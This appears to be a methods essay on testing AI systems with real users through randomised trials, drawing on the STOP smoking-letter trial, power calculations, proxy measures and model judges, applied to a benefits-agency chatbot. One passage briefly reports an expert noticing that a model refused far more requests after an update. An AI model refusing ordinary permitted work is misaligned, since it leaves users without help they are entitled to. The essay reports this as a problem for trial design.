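Even a trial with thousands of people can leave important questions open. *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues) describes a test of STOP, a natural language generation (NLG) program that wrote personalised letters encouraging people to give up smoking. Smokers in Aberdeen filled in a four-page questionnaire, and the program based each letter on their answers, such as why they smoked and whether they intended to stop.

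The researchers randomly divided 2,553 smokers into three groups. One group received personalised letters. Another received a standard letter, which was essentially what the program produced from a blank questionnaire. The third received only a note of thanks. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, report the results after six months:

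| Letter | Confirmed to have stopped smoking | Remembered receiving a letter about stopping | Kept the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 30 of 857 (3.5%) | 64% | 29% |
| Standard | 37 of 846 (4.4%) | 46% | 19% |
| None | 22 of 850 (2.6%) | 21% | Not applicable |

People were more likely to remember and keep the personalised letters, but no more likely to stop smoking. If the researchers had measured only whether people remembered and kept the letters, they would probably have recommended personalisation. The results also show how unreliable self-reports can be. A fifth of the people who had received no advice said they remembered getting it. Of the 154 people who said they had stopped smoking, saliva tests confirmed only 89, although some of the others had missed the test or started smoking again before it.

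The standard letter made the comparison much more informative. Comparing the personalised letter only with no letter might have made any benefit look like a success for personalisation. The standard letter, which needed no information about the reader, did at least as well as the personalised one. There was some evidence that it worked better than no letter, though this could be due to chance, and it was cheap at £89 for each additional person who stopped.

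The trial had less power than its designers planned. They expected 8% of the control group to stop smoking and wanted to detect a rise to 13%, which required 590 people per group. They recruited about 850 per group, but only 2.6% of the control group stopped. At that rate, the trial could reliably detect only a doubling, to about 5.2%. The confidence interval for the personalised letter, compared with the standard one, runs from about 2.7 percentage points worse to 1 point better. A large advantage is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is possible and could be worthwhile for something as cheap as a letter.

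Reiter and colleagues could not tell why personalisation had failed. Perhaps a letter's content matters less than its coming from the doctor. Perhaps four pages of multiple-choice answers reveal too little about a person's life. The program may also have chosen the wrong content, since only about a third of the personalised letters gave practical tips on stopping smoking, whereas every standard letter did. Or personalisation may have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, that were too small for the trial to detect an effect.

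The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or £30 per person. It had to be large because so few people stop smoking. The researchers also ran cheaper studies, such as asking people which of two letters they preferred, and found them easier to interpret. They still regarded these as a supplement to the trial, their only study that measured whether people stopped smoking. *Lessons from a failure*, a 2003 paper on the same trial, argues that AI researchers rarely publish negative results and should consider more carefully how and when to report them. If they publish only their successes, anyone who reviews the evidence later will overestimate how well such systems work.

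### Choices that can change the result

A trial needs fewer participants if each person works both with and without the chatbot, because differences in ability largely cancel out. Suppose 60 people each complete one page with the chatbot and a similar page without it. If the correlation between a person's two times is 0.5, the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect falls from 110 seconds to about 55. But people who have had help with one page may do better on the next without it. Randomising the order spreads this effect over both conditions but doesn't remove it. Most claimants complete the form only once, so the agency should use different people for each condition.

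The agency can reduce the effect of differences in ability by giving everyone a short test before assigning them to groups. If the test scores have a correlation of r with a later outcome such as time, adjusting for them reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about a quarter, and one of 0.7 by about half. The test has to come first because using the chatbot could affect people's scores.

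Accounting for earlier scores can also change how researchers interpret a result. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed data from 1,074 people in five studies. In one of them, a trip-planning study, performance with unreliable advice seemed to depend on complexity, but this pattern became much weaker once the analysis accounted for people's initial performance.

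A chatbot that helps on average can still do harm when it is wrong. Liu's method records a person's answer before the advice, whether the advice is right, and the person's final answer. If claimants get 70% of certain questions right alone but only 50% after the chatbot gives them wrong answers, the wrong advice has lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points. The agency also needs to measure how much claimants gain from correct advice. In a study of judgements about art, people who were less misled by wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

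**Incentives.** A mistake on the form could cost a real claimant months of income, while a paid volunteer loses nothing. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, the right incentives may dramatically change how well participants do. If the agency can't recruit real claimants, it should at least pay volunteers more for a correct form.

**Outside tools.** People in the control group, who aren't given the agency's chatbot, can still use another one at home. Suppose 30% of them do, and benefit as much as the people given the agency's chatbot. The control group's completion rate then rises from 50% to 53%, the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the trial needs about 780 people per group instead of 385.

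The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or not penalizing them for admitting they had used other tools. These precautions make sense if the agency is comparing its chatbot with no AI at all. But if it wants to know whether the chatbot improves on the help people normally use, it should let participants use other chatbots and record how often they do.

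The agency should count claimants who never open the chatbot as part of the chatbot group, because those who choose to use it may be more capable or determined than those who don't. Suppose 60% of the group use it, and the whole group's completion rate is 6 percentage points above the control group's. Offering the chatbot therefore raises completion by 6 points. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, the average benefit to those who use it is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. The 6-point figure is more relevant to a launch, since the agency can't make anyone use the chatbot.

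**People who refuse the control condition.** METR's second trial of programmers was weakened because some refused to work without AI. The agency can make the control condition more acceptable by promising everyone the chatbot afterwards, or by introducing it place by place in a random order. If too many people still refuse, it can compare two chatbots instead. Comparing two chatbots also helps with the problem that people who know they have AI may try harder or expect more of it.

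**Changes to the model.** One of Paskov and colleagues' experts noticed that a model refused far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The agency should ask its supplier to keep one version unchanged throughout the trial. If the supplier can't, the agency should record the date of each change and describe the result as the effect of a service that changed during the trial.

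### How to check a cheaper measure

The agency can't run a trial for every change to its chatbot, so it needs a cheaper measure that predicts a trial's results. Medical researchers call such measures surrogate endpoints. A surrogate that predicts which patients live longer can still fail to show which drugs work, as cholesterol did with cholestyramine.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies a method from medical research to AI products. Each past change to a product has two measured effects, one on a proxy measure and one on the outcome. The proxy can replace a trial only if the first effect predicts the second across many comparable changes.

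Most proxies have not passed a test this strict. Satisfied claimants may complete the form more often only because people with easy cases are both more satisfied and more likely to finish. In that case, making the chatbot friendlier could raise satisfaction without raising completion.

Schultzberg turns the idea into a rule for deciding whether to launch a change, drop it or send it to a trial. In an invented example, a company has tested 200 changes to a customer-support system, and the effects on the proxy explain 60% of the variation in the effects on the outcome. The company accepts a 10% risk that a change it launches does not help, or that a change it drops would have helped. Without a trial, it can then launch a change that raises the proxy by at least 2.94 points and drop one that lowers it by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes meet the first condition and 6% the second. The other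 80% still need a trial, even though the proxy is strong and the company can learn from 200 past trials, which few organisations have.

Estimating the relationship is also difficult:

- **Random error makes a good proxy look worse.** In Schultzberg's example, the share of variation explained would appear to be only 24% if the company ignored the random errors in its past results. Subtracting the known size of those errors from the observed variation largely corrects this.
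- **Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless proxy look good.** Suppose new models raise both the cheap measure and completion, while small changes in wording affect neither. Together they show a strong relationship, even if the cheap measure can't tell a good new model from a bad one, or good wording from bad.
- **A biased judge can reverse a result.** Suppose a model judge recognises 90% of the old system's good answers but only 87% of the new system's. In Schultzberg's example, a real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25. Testing more answers makes the wrong result more precise.

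Evidence from real products is mixed. Schultzberg analysed 183 randomised headline tests from the website Upworthy, using GPT-4o-mini to rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Differences in the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks, so under the rule every headline went to a trial. Clarity was unlikely to predict clicks well, since people may click on a headline because it leaves something out. A precise measure can therefore be a bad proxy, but this example doesn't show that model judges usually are.

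At Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million customers, simulations did much better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that simulated results correlated strongly with results from real customers for a system that handles questions about card deliveries. In a large randomised test, the share of customers who managed without human staff was 29 percentage points higher than with earlier versions. This is encouraging because the test involved customers with real problems. But the correlation may not hold for other kinds of request, and customers who give up may also count as having managed without staff.

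### From quick checks to periodic trials

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose using cheap tests on many systems and expensive ones on few. They would begin with benchmarks of the model alone, continue with substitutes for human users, and keep trials with real participants mainly for systems that are close to release. The agency could follow this plan and add checks after the launch:

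| Test | What the agency learns | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions about benefit rules | Whether the chatbot gets basic facts wrong | Every version |
| Simulated claimants, and ten real ones whom staff observe | Where people get confused or leave out information | Versions that pass the first test |
| Randomised trial | How many more people complete the form correctly | Before launch and after major changes |
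| Randomised comparison among live users | Whether the cheaper tests still predict the outcome | Regularly, for a random selection of changes |

The benchmark should have a modest pass mark that rejects only chatbots that are plainly unfit, because a slightly less accurate chatbot may explain itself better and lead more people to fill in the form correctly. Watching ten people use a chatbot can reveal an obvious problem before the agency spends money on a trial, but it can't show how much the chatbot helps.

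After the launch, the agency should still run trials of some changes that it would otherwise have accepted or dropped based on the proxy measure alone. Schultzberg points out that without these trials, the agency would see outcomes only for changes with middling proxy scores. It could not tell from its data if large gains on the proxy measure stopped producing more correct forms.

### Should evaluators test people and AI together?

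Kulveit and colleagues want tests of people working with AI to become standard in AI evaluation. They argue that benchmarks that set a model against a person encourage developers to build replacements for workers. Tests of people and AI together would reward other abilities, such as asking good questions, expressing uncertainty and helping people learn.

Testing a system without the people who will use it leaves out part of what determines the result. This is a reason for better measurement whether or not benchmarks affect employment. Developers plausibly build what benchmarks reward, but how much this affects employment is speculative, since companies also have financial reasons to automate work.

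Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first experiment that gives real software problems to programmers alone, AI alone, and programmers who work with AI either in conversation or by delegating tasks. The experiment would also measure how well the programmers work without help before and after. This design can show whether AI helps people and whether people improve on what AI does alone.

Cost is the most common objection. The smoking trial cost £30 per person. At that rate, a trial with 770 claimants would cost about £23,000, before inflation. That is a small sum for a national service but a large one for a research group comparing twenty models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared platforms for recruiting participants and running tests, which would mainly reduce fixed costs. They also suggest simulated users, but only for early screening.

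Trials are harder to run quickly in research than in a working service. One expert cited by Paskov and colleagues complained that reviewers ask for results on another model as if a trial were a benchmark, even though each new model requires new participants. An agency already has a steady supply of participants. If 500 people start the form each week, it can fill two groups of 385 in less than two weeks and have the results two weeks later. Trials of lasting effects, such as whether claimants can complete their next form alone, will always take longer.

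A trial withholds help from some people who need it, which is a strong ethical objection if good evidence already shows that the chatbot works. Without that evidence, nobody knows which group is better off, and launching the chatbot for everyone would expose far more people to its mistakes. The agency still has to obtain consent, set rules in advance for stopping the trial if the chatbot does harm, and offer it to the control group afterwards if it works. It could also have staff correct serious mistakes in both groups' forms before they affect payments, as long as it first records what each claimant submitted.

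Trials with users can still be useful when an agent can do a whole task alone. If an agent completes the form from payslips and bank records, the agency can check the agent's forms against correct ones without recruiting anyone. But the claimant still has to supply the records, mention anything they don't show, such as a partner who has just moved out, and approve the form. The agency could therefore randomly assign claimants either to approve the agent's form as it stands or to answer a few questions about their circumstances first, and compare how many forms are correct in each group.
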